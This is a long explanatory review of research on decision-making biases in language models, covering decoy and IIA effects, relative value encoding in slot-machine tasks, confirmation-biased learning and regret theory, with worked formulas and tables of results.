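| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 3.0-fold | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 2.4-fold | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.644 | 2.1-fold | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.763 | 1.6-fold | 0.162 | 3.0 |
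| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 1.5-fold | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.824 | 1.4-fold | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.920 | 1.2-fold | 0.039 | 4.1 |

More decisive models tended to score worse on the index, with a rank correlation of −0.58 across the twelve models and −0.78 without Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Adjusting for decisiveness moves Llama 3.1 (8B) from first to tenth and Gemma 4 from last to joint second.

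Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the most interesting exception because it had the third-best index despite being the second most decisive model. Its underlying values therefore seem to have changed very little. Buchanan and Foster's estimate of its decisiveness is imprecise, but if they overestimated it by two standard errors, the change in value would be 0.6 points instead of 0.4, still the smallest in the table. Gemma 2 (9B) shows the largest change in value.

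Sampling noise probably lowered the scores of the four GPT and Claude models, but probably not enough to explain scores as low as 0.30 to 0.59. The conversion to value is particularly uncertain for the Claude models, because return and risk explained their choices less well than those of the GPT and Gemini models. The table is therefore good evidence that IIA violations are widespread, but a poor basis for judging which of two models has more stable preferences.

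The models' ranking depends little on the wording of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven models with public weights two other versions of the prompt, one with a compact layout and one with more neutral phrasing. Gemma 4 came last each time, and no model moved more than one place from its original rank. The scores were less stable than the ranking. Gemma 4's index rose from 0.12 to 0.28 with the compact layout, which corresponds to a sixfold change in odds instead of a fifteenfold one.

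Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position also makes a model's odds of choosing one option over another less stable when a new option is added. They offered each model the same portfolio twice, under two labels. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (14B) put almost all of their probability on one label and had a low IIA index. But Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also put almost all of its probability on one label and scored 0.80 for IIA, while Gemma 2 (9B) split its probability roughly 60–40 and scored 0.33. The position and IIA scores use the same formula, so a model that tends to produce large gaps between logits will do badly on both. Position may be part of the explanation, but these results don't establish it.

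### Weaker preferences and reversed choices

The model's favourite often stays the same even when the odds change a lot. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings stayed relatively stable but the strength of their preferences did not, and that this instability shows up in choices only when two options are almost equally attractive. They do not report how often the favourite changed, but their other measurements suggest when it could.

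When a higher return came with a higher risk, the seven models with public weights preferred one portfolio to the other by average log odds of 4.2, or about 67 to 1, after correction for position. A threefold shift in the odds away from the favourite would reduce that to about 22 to 1, which would rarely alter a choice. When the two portfolios were about equally attractive by the model's own standards, the average was 1.8, or 6 to 1. A threefold shift would still leave the favourite ahead at 2 to 1, although many individual pairs must have started closer than 6 to 1. A fifteenfold shift would reverse odds of 6 to 1, but a model as decisive as Gemma 4 probably starts with more lopsided odds.

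In the survey example from *Measuring the Machine*, "very important" also remained the most probable answer by a wide margin after the unpopular answer was removed. The shift in odds would not matter to someone who uses only the top answer, but it would affect estimates of how confident the model is or what share of a population would give each answer.

Rajput and colleagues counted how often an added option changed Jev's top choice. On the banking questions where both original answers had at least 5% of the probability, the top choice changed in 14–16% of cases after most kinds of addition, and in 31% after a paraphrase of the wrong answer. These rates are at least double those for all the banking questions. Adding a single option hardly changed accuracy, which stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, so the changes must have corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

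The hiring experiment is at the sensitive end of this range because Valkanova and Yordanov tried to match the candidates closely. The same decoy would probably change far fewer decisions in a pool with one outstanding candidate. But shortlisted candidates are often closely matched, and recruiters are most likely to want help when they are.

### Direct comparisons with people

Decoys can affect ratings as well as choices. When people and language models judged the credibility of information, a more conspicuous piece of misinformation (the decoy) could make another piece of misinformation seem more credible. The effect appeared in both groups, but across more topics and conditions in the models. Larger and more recent models were better at telling credible information from misinformation, but were also more likely to raise their rating of misinformation when the decoy was present.

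Even when models and people respond in the same direction, a model may be a poor guide to how a particular person will respond. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked each person and their twin the same new questions in 19 studies, one of which covered the attraction and compromise effects.

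Across the 164 outcomes in the 19 studies, the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins averaged only 0.20. On 105 of the outcomes, the average twin differed significantly from the average person. Giving the model information about the person raised its score only slightly, from 0.734 to 0.748 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

Peng and colleagues list five general distortions in the twins, including hyper-rationality, a tendency to answer more rationally than people do. A model that learned from human writing may therefore not reproduce every human bias at full strength. Twins built on the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not perform significantly better than those built on GPT-4.1.

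## How outcomes of unchosen options shape what an agent learns

Researchers usually use slot machines to test whether the options an agent passes up affect what it learns, and not just what it picks from the current options. The agent repeatedly chooses between the same two machines, and each time it sees what the chosen machine paid and what the other would have paid. Later, it chooses between machines it has never seen together.

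### A test on new pairings

In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) adapted a task of this kind from an experiment on people. The task had eight machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Individual payouts were usually within a dollar or two of the average. After each choice, the researchers added both machines' payouts to a record that the model saw in its next prompt. Each pair came up five times. The model then chose once from each of the 28 possible pairings. It got no further feedback, but the whole record stayed in the prompt.

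The most informative new pairing sets the $18 machine, which had beaten its partner, against the $21 machine, which had lost to its partner. An agent that has learned what each machine pays will take the $21 machine, while one that has learned only which machines won will take the $18 machine. GPT-4 Turbo took the $21 machine in only 17% of runs. It did slightly worse on the two similar pairings with a $3 gap, but chose correctly 90% of the time when the gap was $15. Llama 2 (70B) performed at about chance on the $3 gaps. The researchers left two weaker models out of this analysis because they had learned too little from the record.

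In another version, each line of the record also showed how many dollars more or less one machine had paid than the other. GPT-4 Turbo then took the better machine in 3% of the choices with a $3 gap. Llama 2 took the $33 machine over the $18 machine in 6 of 30 runs.

Hayes and colleagues called this version the "Regret" condition, but it doesn't test regret in the sense used here. The record didn't show which machines the models had picked, so they couldn't tell which payouts they had missed. Habit therefore can't explain the bias, which came from seeing two outcomes together and not from having passed one up.

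The models could use the payouts correctly when the prompt guided them to. When asked to estimate each machine's expected payout before choosing, both models chose the better machine in at least 80% of these difficult pairings. Listing each payout on its own line, instead of in pairs, also nearly removed the bias in GPT-4 Turbo, but not in Llama 2.

### Five tasks and 1,200 runs

The same researchers ran a larger study, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024), with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mixtral (8x7B). Its five tasks had between four and ten machines, offered mostly in pairs but sometimes in threes. Some tasks had payouts that varied around an average, others had all-or-nothing wins, and one included losses. They ran each model on each task 30 times with a neutral record and 30 times with a record that spelled out the comparisons, for a total of 1,200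 runs.

| Average over tasks and models | Neutral record | Record with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best machine during training | 74.6% | 81.5% |
| Chose the best machine in the later test | 77.1% | 73.4% |
| Chose the machine with the better relative record in the later test | 69.8% | 82.9% |

Spelling out the comparisons helped the models choose within the original pairs but hurt their choices when the researchers mixed the pairs up. A comparison shows which machine in a pair is better but gives little information about how either compares with a machine from another pair. The effect varied by model. GPT-4 was already close to perfect by the end of training in four of the five tasks and gained nothing from the comparisons there, while Llama 2 did slightly better with them in the later test.

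The fall in accuracy looks small partly because past winners are often the better machines. In the task with eight machines that pay in dollars, 16 of the possible pairings match a machine that won in its original pair against one that lost. The past winner pays more in 10 of them, so an agent that always chose the better machine would take the past winner 62.5% of the time. The four models took it 72.1% of the time with the neutral record and 92.6% with the comparisons.

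By this standard, the models showed a significant bias in two tasks with the neutral record and in four with the comparisons. The remaining task was poorly suited to detecting a bias, because even a perfect chooser would take the past winner in 96.9% of its pairings.

In one task, the machine that paid more in most rounds could have the lower average payout. In one pair, for example, one machine paid $26 every time, while the other paid $27 in 80% of rounds and $12 in the rest, an average of $24. The models tended to favour machines that paid more than their partners in most rounds, even when their average was lower. Hayes and colleagues therefore defined a machine's relative value by how often it paid more than its partner, not by whether it paid more on average. A journal version, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (2025), reports the same signs of relative encoding.

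### How much comparison it takes to reverse a choice

To estimate how strongly the models relied on comparisons, Hayes and colleagues fitted a formula for the value that an agent stores after seeing a payout:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute + ω × relative

Both parts run from 0 to 1. The absolute part is the payout's position in the range of all payouts seen so far. The relative part is its position in the range of payouts from that round, so with two machines it is 1 for the higher payout and 0 for the lower. The weight ω (omega) is 0 for an agent that stores only the absolute part and 1 for an agent that stores only the relative part.

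Suppose payouts have ranged from $12 to $39. A payout of $18 has an absolute value of (18 − 12) / 27, or 0.22, and a payout of $21 has an absolute value of 0.33. If the $18 machine beat its partner and the $21 machine lost to its own, their stored values are

v(18) = (1 − ω) × 0.22 + ω

v(21) = (1 − ω) × 0.33

The two values are equal at ω = 0.1, and above that the agent values the worse machine more highly. Such a small weight is enough because the relative part ignores the size of a win. It is 1 whether a machine beats its partner by $1 or $20, while a $3 difference in payout changes the absolute part by only 0.11. Larger differences in payout require a larger ω, so with the same range, the agent values a past winner above a past loser that pays $9 more once ω exceeds 0.25, and above one that pays $15 more once ω exceeds 0.36.

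The fitted values of ω averaged 0.131 with the neutral record and 0.264 with the comparisons. In this example, an ω of 0.131 would be just enough to reverse a $3 gap, and 0.264 would be just enough to reverse a $9 gap. Because the averages cover tasks with different ranges and the models' choices were partly random, these thresholds show where the more likely choice would switch, though individual choices could still go either way.

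The formula is not the only possible explanation of the results. A learning model with no relative part reproduced some of the bias, but not all of it, when it gave extra weight to outcomes that agreed with earlier expectations.

### A model with pretraining only

Developers had fine-tuned all four of these models to chat or follow instructions, so the bias might have come from that training. As a first check, Hayes and colleagues tested Gemma (7B), a Google model that had only been pretrained, on the task with the eight dollar machines. With the neutral record, it chose the machine with the better relative record 61% of the time, close to the 62.5% expected of a perfect chooser. With the comparisons, it did so 91% of the time.

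The model's internal activity changed in the same direction. In its final hidden layer, 3% of units responded to the difference in relative value between the two machines on offer when the record was neutral, and 72% did when the record included comparisons. The share that responded to the difference in absolute value fell from 19% to 2%.

So a model can rely heavily on relative value without any preference training, at least when the prompt states the comparisons. The neutral record is less informative, because Gemma showed only weak signs of learning from it and may not have known the machines well enough to show a bias. Hayes and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and it comes from one small model on one task. One explanation they offer for relative encoding in language models is that people's writing reflects their biases, and models learn them from it.

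### Good news about the chosen machine, bad news about the other

Whether an agent treats an outcome differently because it passed up that option is a separate question. Answering it requires a record of which machine the agent chose. In *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) used such records with an early Claude model from Anthropic, identified as Claude 1.3 in the preprint and Claude 1.2 in the conference version.

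They analysed the choices with a standard model of learning, in which an agent adjusts its estimate of a machine after each payout:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when the machine pays more than expected. The learning rate α (alpha) determines how far the estimate moves. Schubert and colleagues used separate learning rates for positive and negative prediction errors, and looked for the values that best explained the model's choices.

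In the simplest task, the record showed only the chosen machine's payout, which was either 50 cents or nothing. The best-fitting learning rates were 0.86 for payouts better than expected and 0.08 for payouts worse than expected. At those rates, an estimate of 25 cents for a machine rises to about 47 cents after a win but falls only to 23 cents after a loss. People show a milder version of this pattern. Seven other models also showed the pattern, including versions of Llama 2 with and without chat training.

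In another task, Claude made 40 visits to each of 16 simulated casinos, each time choosing one of two machines and winning or losing one point. In half of the casinos, the record also showed what the other machine would have earned. Claude again learned more from good news about the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad news about the machine it had passed up. Psychologists call this tendency to learn more from outcomes that support a choice confirmation bias. A learning model with two rates, one for outcomes that supported the choice and one for outcomes that counted against it, explained the behaviour better than a model with four separate rates.

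Claude used the outcomes of the machines it didn't choose. Its performance regret at the end of the task was 0.02 when it saw every machine's payout, compared with 0.07 when it saw only the chosen machine's payout.

In another task, some lines of the record described visits when someone else had played. Claude learned equally from good and bad news on those visits, but still learned more from good news than from bad about machines it had chosen itself.

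### Why this favours past choices

Suppose an agent uses a learning rate of 0.4 for outcomes that support its choice and 0.1 for outcomes that count against it. It values machines A and B at 0 and chooses A. A wins a point and B loses one. Both outcomes support its choice, so A's value rises to 0.4 and B's falls to −0.4.

In the next round, A loses and B wins. The agent gives both pieces of news little weight, so A's value falls to 0.26 and B's rises to −0.26. If the agent always chooses the machine with the higher value, it will stay with A until A has lost four rounds in a row. An agent with equal rates for all four kinds of news would prefer B after the first of those losses, whatever the rate.

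Strong regret would have the opposite effect. An agent that learned most when it saw that the other machine would have paid more would give extra weight to B's wins and A's losses, and would switch quickly. The confirmation pattern favors the choice already made, so it is evidence against this kind of regret in learning. An agent could still try to avoid regret it expects to feel later, which is the subject of regret theory.

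### Agents trained only on slot machines

Schubert and colleagues also trained small networks, with the same basic design as a language model, only on slot-machine tasks. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. In each of 5,000 training episodes, they drew new winning probabilities for the machines, let the agent play, and adjusted its weights to increase its total reward. They then fixed the weights and gave the agents the same tests they had given Claude.

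These agents outperformed both Claude and people, and their fitted learning rates showed the same patterns. They learned more from good news about the chosen machine and from bad news about the unchosen one, and this imbalance was stronger than Claude's. It also disappeared on visits where the agent had not made the choice. These agents had never seen human writing, so the patterns can't depend on imitating it. Schubert and colleagues suggest that unequal learning may be a rational strategy in such tasks.

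A simpler possibility is that the learner has no bias. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that an unbiased learner can look biased under this kind of analysis. Godara simulated agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If such an agent starts with no opinion about a machine and has seen it pay out or fail n times, the next outcome moves its estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error. The learning rate is therefore 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/23 for the twenty-first. The same formula applies to good and bad news, and to chosen and unchosen machines.

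When Godara fitted the usual model, in which learning rates stay constant over time, these unbiased agents appeared to have a confirmation bias. The agents switch machines less often as their learning rates fall. A model with constant rates can't represent that fall, so it fits the reduced switching by giving less weight to evidence that contradicts the choice.

This objection applies especially to the agents trained on slot machines. Such training is known to produce approximately Bayesian learners, so their apparent bias may come from the analysis. The same could be true of Claude, although Godara studied simulated agents and data from people, not language models. The result about other players' visits doesn't rule this out, because the trained agents showed that pattern too. Schubert and colleagues themselves warn that some other process could explain the learning rates. Claude may have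 repeated its choices without distorting what it saw.

Some evidence that agents favor their own choices doesn't depend on fitted learning rates. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested whether language models would change an answer after receiving advice. The models changed their answers less often when they could see their earlier answer, even if the advice opposed it. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the earlier answer to another model. The result resembles the difference between Claude's own visits and other people's, but the task involved no payouts, so it can't show how models learn from forgone ones.

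### What newer models do

In later experiments with full feedback, models switched options readily. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash play one of four games for 100 rounds each. Some received the history as an ordinary conversation, and others received a complete list of past rounds in every prompt.

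The researchers compared the choices with simple rules. One rule picks whichever option had the higher payoff in the last round, even if the agent passed it up. Another, called win-stay lose-shift, repeats the last choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switches. It does not use the payoff of the option passed up. The table shows how often each rule matched the actual choices, averaged over the four games.

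| Player | Matched "pick what paid more last round" | Matched "win-stay lose-shift" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 84% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 91% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 82% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 78% | 88% |
| People | 67% | 50% |

Most of the models' choices fitted the rule that uses the foregone payoff, except GPT-4o mini's in conversation. The exception was clearest in a game where one option always gave 0 points and the other usually lost 1 but occasionally gained 10. Although GPT-4o mini was shown the foregone payoffs, win-stay lose-shift, which ignores them, matched 92% of its choices, while the rule that uses them matched only 56%.

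Relying on the last round can lower an agent's score. In another game, one option always gave 0 points, while the other gave 1 point in 90% of rounds and lost 10 in the rest, for an average loss of 0.1 points. The models chose the losing option 74–90% of the time, compared with 71% for people. The models avoided it immediately after a large loss, but this effect had almost disappeared a round later. Like the models that Hayes and colleagues tested, they favoured an option that usually won over one that was better on average.

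These results don't show regret. Strong regret would predict switching to an option that would have paid more, but so would a model that picks the larger of the last two payoffs, whether it had missed out on 1 point or 100. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the size of the missed payoff without changing which option is better.

These models seem to do the opposite of Claude, which stuck with its choices. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the experiments used different models, payoffs and prompts, and Horowitz and Plonsky did not fit learning rates. But a confirmation bias strong enough to keep a model choosing the same option through several losses would not fit the behaviour of Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose choices in conversation all matched the last-round rule in one game.

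When models see only the reward from the option they chose, they can switch very rarely, even after losses. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 two options that each produced a reward 25% of the time. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3% of losses, and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of runs, each model chose the same option at least 80% of the time, while people split their choices about evenly.

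The options in that game were equally good, so staying with one did no harm. When one option gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models mostly found the better one and kept choosing it. These models may have switched so much less than those tested by Horowitz and Plonsky because they lacked information about the other option. But the two experiments used different models, so a proper test would give the same model both kinds of feedback.

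Newer models can also learn well from rewards without seeing the payoffs of the options they passed up. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on a card game in which the decks with the larger immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five outperformed the human participants. This shows that they could identify good options, but not whether they stored the payoffs in relative or absolute terms.

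Reasoning models may be less prone to relative encoding. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a 2026 comparison of 20 models, found that reasoning models chose similarly whether they saw a description of the possible payoffs or a record of past ones, while conversational models often chose differently. A model that works out averages from a record should have little trouble with new pairings, as GPT-4 Turbo did once Hayes and colleagues asked it to estimate payouts first. None of these later experiments tested new pairings, so it is unknown whether reasoning models would still take the $18 machine over the $21 one.

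## Regret between gambles, and whether models show it

The slot-machine experiments measured what agents learned after seeing outcomes. Regret theory is about the regret a chooser expects before choosing. David Bell proposed the theory in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in a separate paper. In it, the value of a gamble depends partly on what the chooser gives up to take it.

### The formula

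Walls, Howes and Lewis (2024), in *Regret Theory Predicts Decoy Effects in Risky and Multi-attribute Choice*, restate the theory for two gambles in a form equivalent to

value of A when B is the alternative = Σₛ pₛ × [u(aₛ) + R(u(aₛ) − u(bₛ))]

A state s is one way things could turn out, and pₛ is its probability. In that state, A pays aₛ and B pays bₛ. The function u measures how much the chooser would enjoy a payoff if there had been no alternative. R subtracts from that enjoyment when B would have been better (regret) and may add to it when B would have been worse (rejoicing).

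In their example, gamble A pays $11 or $3 depending on one coin toss, and gamble B pays $13 or nothing depending on another. The two tosses give four equally likely states.

| A pays | B pays | Missed by choosing A | Missed by choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 | $13 | $2 | $0 |
| $11 | $0 | $0 | $11 |
| $3 | $13 | $10 | $0 |
| $3 | $0 | $0 | $3 |

Suppose that enjoyment equals dollars, rejoicing adds nothing, and regret at missing out on d dollars subtracts d²/10. A pays $7 on average and B pays $6.50. Regret lowers A's average value by $2.60 to $4.40, and B's by $3.25 to $3.25, so A's advantage grows from $0.50 to $1.15.

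The square matters because, when the chooser will learn how both gambles turned out, regret can change the choice only if large misses count disproportionately. Suppose instead that regret cost k dollars for every dollar missed. It would then cost 3k for A and 3.5k for B. The difference, 0.5k, is k times the difference in average payoff, and the same relationship holds for any two such gambles. Proportional regret therefore increases the better gamble's advantage but never changes which one the agent picks.

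### From regret to menu dependence

A simpler rule, minimax regret, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, and it shows clearly how regret can make a choice depend on which other options are available. Suppose there are two possible states and three options.

| Option | Pays in state 1 | Pays in state 2 | Largest regret in {A, B} | Largest regret in {A, B, C} |
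|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | not on the menu | 10 |

With only A and B on offer, someone who takes A can miss out on at most 3 (in state 2), and someone who takes B can miss out on at most 5 (in state 1), so the rule picks A. Adding C raises the best available payoff in state 2 from 5 to 12. Taking A can now mean missing out on as much as 10, and taking B as much as 7, so the rule picks B. The rule never picks C, but adding C moves B from never chosen to always chosen, which violates both IIA and regularity.

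C has this effect only because it is the best option in one of the states. An option that is worse than some other option in every state never raises the best available payoff, so adding it doesn't change the choice under minimax regret. A typical decoy is this kind of option. The rule is therefore menu-dependent but can't explain the attraction effect, unless the chooser misjudges what the decoy would pay.

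Walls and colleagues get an attraction effect by measuring regret differently. Their extension assumes the chooser doesn't know which attribute will matter more. For example, car A scores 0.4 for fuel efficiency and 0.6 for comfort, and car B has the reverse. Comfort and fuel efficiency are equally likely to get 90% of the weight. If comfort does, A is worth 0.58 and B is worth 0.42, and if fuel efficiency does, the values swap. Whichever car the buyer chooses, it will be worth 0.16 less than the other in one of the two cases, so the cars tie.

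A third option, the decoy, scores 0.35 for fuel and 0.55 for comfort, worse than A on both. In the version of the model that produces the attraction effect, an option causes regret only if it turns out worse than every alternative, and the regret is measured against the nearest one. If fuel matters, A loses to B but still beats the decoy, so A causes no regret. If comfort matters, B is the worst of the three, 0.11 below the decoy, so B does cause regret. The decoy therefore breaks the tie in A's favour. The same version also produces the compromise effect.

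Another version counts only rejoicing, and only when an option turns out better than every alternative. It produces the similarity effect and a reversed compromise effect. No version produced all three of the usual effects at once. This fits evidence that individual people rarely show all three, but fits less well with the GPT models that Xie and colleagues tested, which showed all three.

The theory has respectable support in people. Walls and colleagues fitted it to classic choices between gambles and reproduced the majority choice in every problem they included. In that fit, missing out by twice as much produced about six times as much regret. With the same settings for enjoyment and regret, the model also reproduced the pattern of an attraction effect among gambles, though they could fit it only to average choices, not individual ones.

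Theories that don't involve regret also predict decoy effects. Some assume that the chooser makes noisy comparisons between attributes, and others that the chooser combines the votes of several internal rankings. In Valkanova and Yordanov's experiment, adding a weaker applicant made GPT-4 more likely to hire the target. Either of these mechanisms could have produced that result, so it can't show that regret was the cause.

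### Realigning the same payoffs

As the earlier coin-toss bets showed, regret depends on which payoffs occur together. A sharper test therefore changes only that pairing and keeps each gamble's payoffs and probabilities fixed. Suppose a die decides the payoffs of two gambles.

| Roll | A pays | B pays, version 1 | B pays, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | £6 | £12 | £18 |
| 3 or 4 | £12 | £18 | £6 |
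| 5 or 6 | £18 | £6 | £12 |

A and B each pay £6, £12 or £18 with equal chances in both versions, so an agent that values each gamble separately should treat the versions alike. Under the squared penalty used earlier, the regret penalty in version 1 is £2.40 for A and £4.80 for B, because only B can pay £12 less than the other gamble. In version 2 the penalties are swapped, so a regret-sensitive agent should choose A in version 1 and B in version 2.

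The direction of the switch would also distinguish regret from a habit of favouring whichever gamble wins most often, since the two predict opposite choices. B pays more than A on four of the six rolls in version 1, so an agent with this habit would choose B there and A in version 2. Several language models in the slot-machine experiments favoured frequent winners.

Treating the two versions of B as separate gambles also produces a cycle, in which the regret-sensitive agent prefers A to version 1, version 1 to version 2, and version 2 to A. If all three are on offer, the agent has to pick one it would have turned down in one of the pairs. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) describes cycles of this general kind as a classic explanation for inconsistent choices between gambles. Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in language models, but they described each portfolio only by its average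 return and its risk. The models therefore had no states to compare, so the result is little evidence about regret.

No one appears to have run the exact realignment test on an AI agent. The closest match is a pair of games in Horowitz and Plonsky's full-feedback experiment with GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one game, option A paid 6 and option B paid 8 in the same half of the rounds, and both paid nothing otherwise. In the other, A paid 6 in the rounds when B paid nothing, and B paid 9 in the rest.

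| Player | Chose B when payoffs rose together | Chose B when one paid as the other didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, full list | 96% | 61% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, conversation | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 77% | 53% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 59% | 51% |
| People | 91% | 65% |

The alignment seems to have mattered a great deal, but in the opposite direction from what regret theory predicts. In the second game, choosing A risks missing 9, while choosing B risks missing only 6. With the squared penalty, B's advantage should grow from 1.2 points to 3.75, but every group chose B less often. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute this to the models mostly following the last round, in which B had given the higher payoff only half the time.

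This is weak evidence against anticipated regret, because the players had to discover the payoffs during the game. People showed the same fall, so difficulty in learning may have hidden any effect of regret. The payoffs also differed slightly between the games. A proper test would state the payoffs and their alignment in the prompt and ask for a single choice.

### Revealing the foregone outcome

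An agent that will never find out what it missed has less to regret. Suppose it can take £5 for certain or gamble on a coin toss that pays £12 or nothing. If the coin is tossed only when the agent gambles, an agent that takes the £5 never learns whether it would have won. If the coin is tossed either way, taking the £5 brings a 50% chance of learning that the gamble would have paid £12. A regret-sensitive agent should be more willing to gamble in the second case, although the payoffs are identical. This is true even if its regret is proportional to the amount missed. If the agent subtracts £1 for each pound it learns it missed, the gamble is worth £3.50 in both cases, while the safe option is worth £5 in the first and £1.50 in the second.

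The agent has to know in advance what it will be shown. The choice should also be its last, because otherwise the agent might want to see the coin toss to help with later choices.

The closest AI experiment, reported in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), gave 11 language models an auction task from an earlier study of people. Each simulated bidder competed against two computerised rivals, and the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. A bidder can regret losing an auction it could have won at a profit. It can also regret bidding more than it needed to win. For example, a bidder who wins with 60 when the next bid is 45 pays about 15 more than necessary.

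After each block of ten auctions, one group of bidders learned the size of any missed opportunity to win. The other group also learned how much more than necessary it had bid when it won. People bid lower when given this extra information. Five of the 11 models also bid significantly lower with it: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 (70B), and the 14B, 32B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and the three smallest models did not. None of the models used extended reasoning.

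The lower bids may reflect learning rather than regret. The models received the information between bids, and a bidder that cares only about profit will also bid less once it learns that it has been overpaying. This explanation is more likely because the models were prompted to maximise profit.

Both groups may have been able to work out the same information. According to Zhang and colleagues, every bidder saw its own bid and the second-highest bid in each auction, so the extra line only stated the difference between them. Hayes and colleagues had already found that spelling out a comparison can change a model's choices even when the underlying numbers stay the same. Nobody seems to have published a test of the cleaner design, in which a model learns before a single choice whether it will see the outcome of the option it passes up.

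### Offering a smaller menu

Realigning payoffs can't detect proportional regret, because that kind of regret never changes the choice of an agent that will learn every outcome anyway. But it can affect which menu the agent prefers. Sarver (2008), in *Anticipating Regret*, illustrates this with a diner who must book a restaurant before knowing what they will feel like eating.

| Dish | Enjoyment if in the mood for beef | Enjoyment if in the mood for chicken | Average |
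|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Chicken | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

The moods are equally likely, and the diner has to order before knowing which applies. At a restaurant that serves only beef, the diner expects an enjoyment of 3 and no regret. At one that serves both beef and chicken, the diner still orders beef, but half the time will wish for chicken, which would have been better by 2. If regret takes away K units of enjoyment for each unit missed, the expected regret is K and the restaurant is worth 3 − K. The diner therefore prefers the beef-only restaurant, despite ordering beef at both. If K is more than 0.5, even a restaurant that serves only chicken is better than the one with a choice.

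In Sarver's model, a menu's value is the highest expected enjoyment it offers, minus K times the expected gap in enjoyment between the chosen option and whichever option turns out best. The choice doesn't affect which option turns out best, so the agent minimises this kind of regret by choosing the option with the highest expected enjoyment. If the agent always learns what would have been best, its choices from a menu would therefore never reveal that K is above zero, but its choices between menus would.

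A tester could offer an AI agent the chance to pay a small fee to remove an option it would not choose anyway. An agent without regret should refuse. But an agent could also prefer shorter menus for reasons other than regret. Sarver proves that if the strength of regret varies with how things turn out, the agent's preferences between menus can be identical to those of someone avoiding temptation. Long lists also lowered Jev's accuracy in Rajput and colleagues' test, so a language model could have a good reason to want fewer options.

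One control is to vary which option the fee removes. Removing an option reduces regret only if that option might have turned out best. An agent that pays the same amount to remove an option that could never have been best is probably just avoiding long menus. None of the AI experiments described so far let an agent choose between menus like this, and it is unclear whether anyone has run this test on an AI agent.

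### A regret equation fitted to models' choices

The most direct attempt to find regret in language models' choices is a supplementary analysis in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik fitted a regret equation to choices between pairs of gambles and compared it with prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice. In prospect theory, the chooser values each gamble separately and sees amounts as gains or losses. Extra money matters less as amounts grow, and the chooser may give small probabilities too much or too little weight.

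Their regret equation starts with the difference δ between what the two gambles pay and adds a regret term:

Q(δ) = δ + κ × sgn(δ) × |δ|^α

The sign function sgn(δ) is 1 when A pays more and −1 when B does. The weight κ (kappa, unrelated to Buchanan and Foster's measure of decisiveness) sets the strength of regret, and α sets how fast it grows with the amount missed. Regret theory needs α above 1 for large misses to hurt disproportionately. The value of A is the average of Q over the possible outcomes:

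R_A = Σᵢ pᵢ × Q(x_A,i − x_B,i)

B's value follows in the same way, and the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(R_A − R_B)))

where λ measures decisiveness. The table gives the correlation between each equation's predictions and the actual choices, both when the prompt described the gambles and when it listed past payoffs.

| Chooser | Regret, described | Prospect theory, described | Regret, past payoffs | Prospect theory, past payoffs |
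|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.48 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.45 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.26 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
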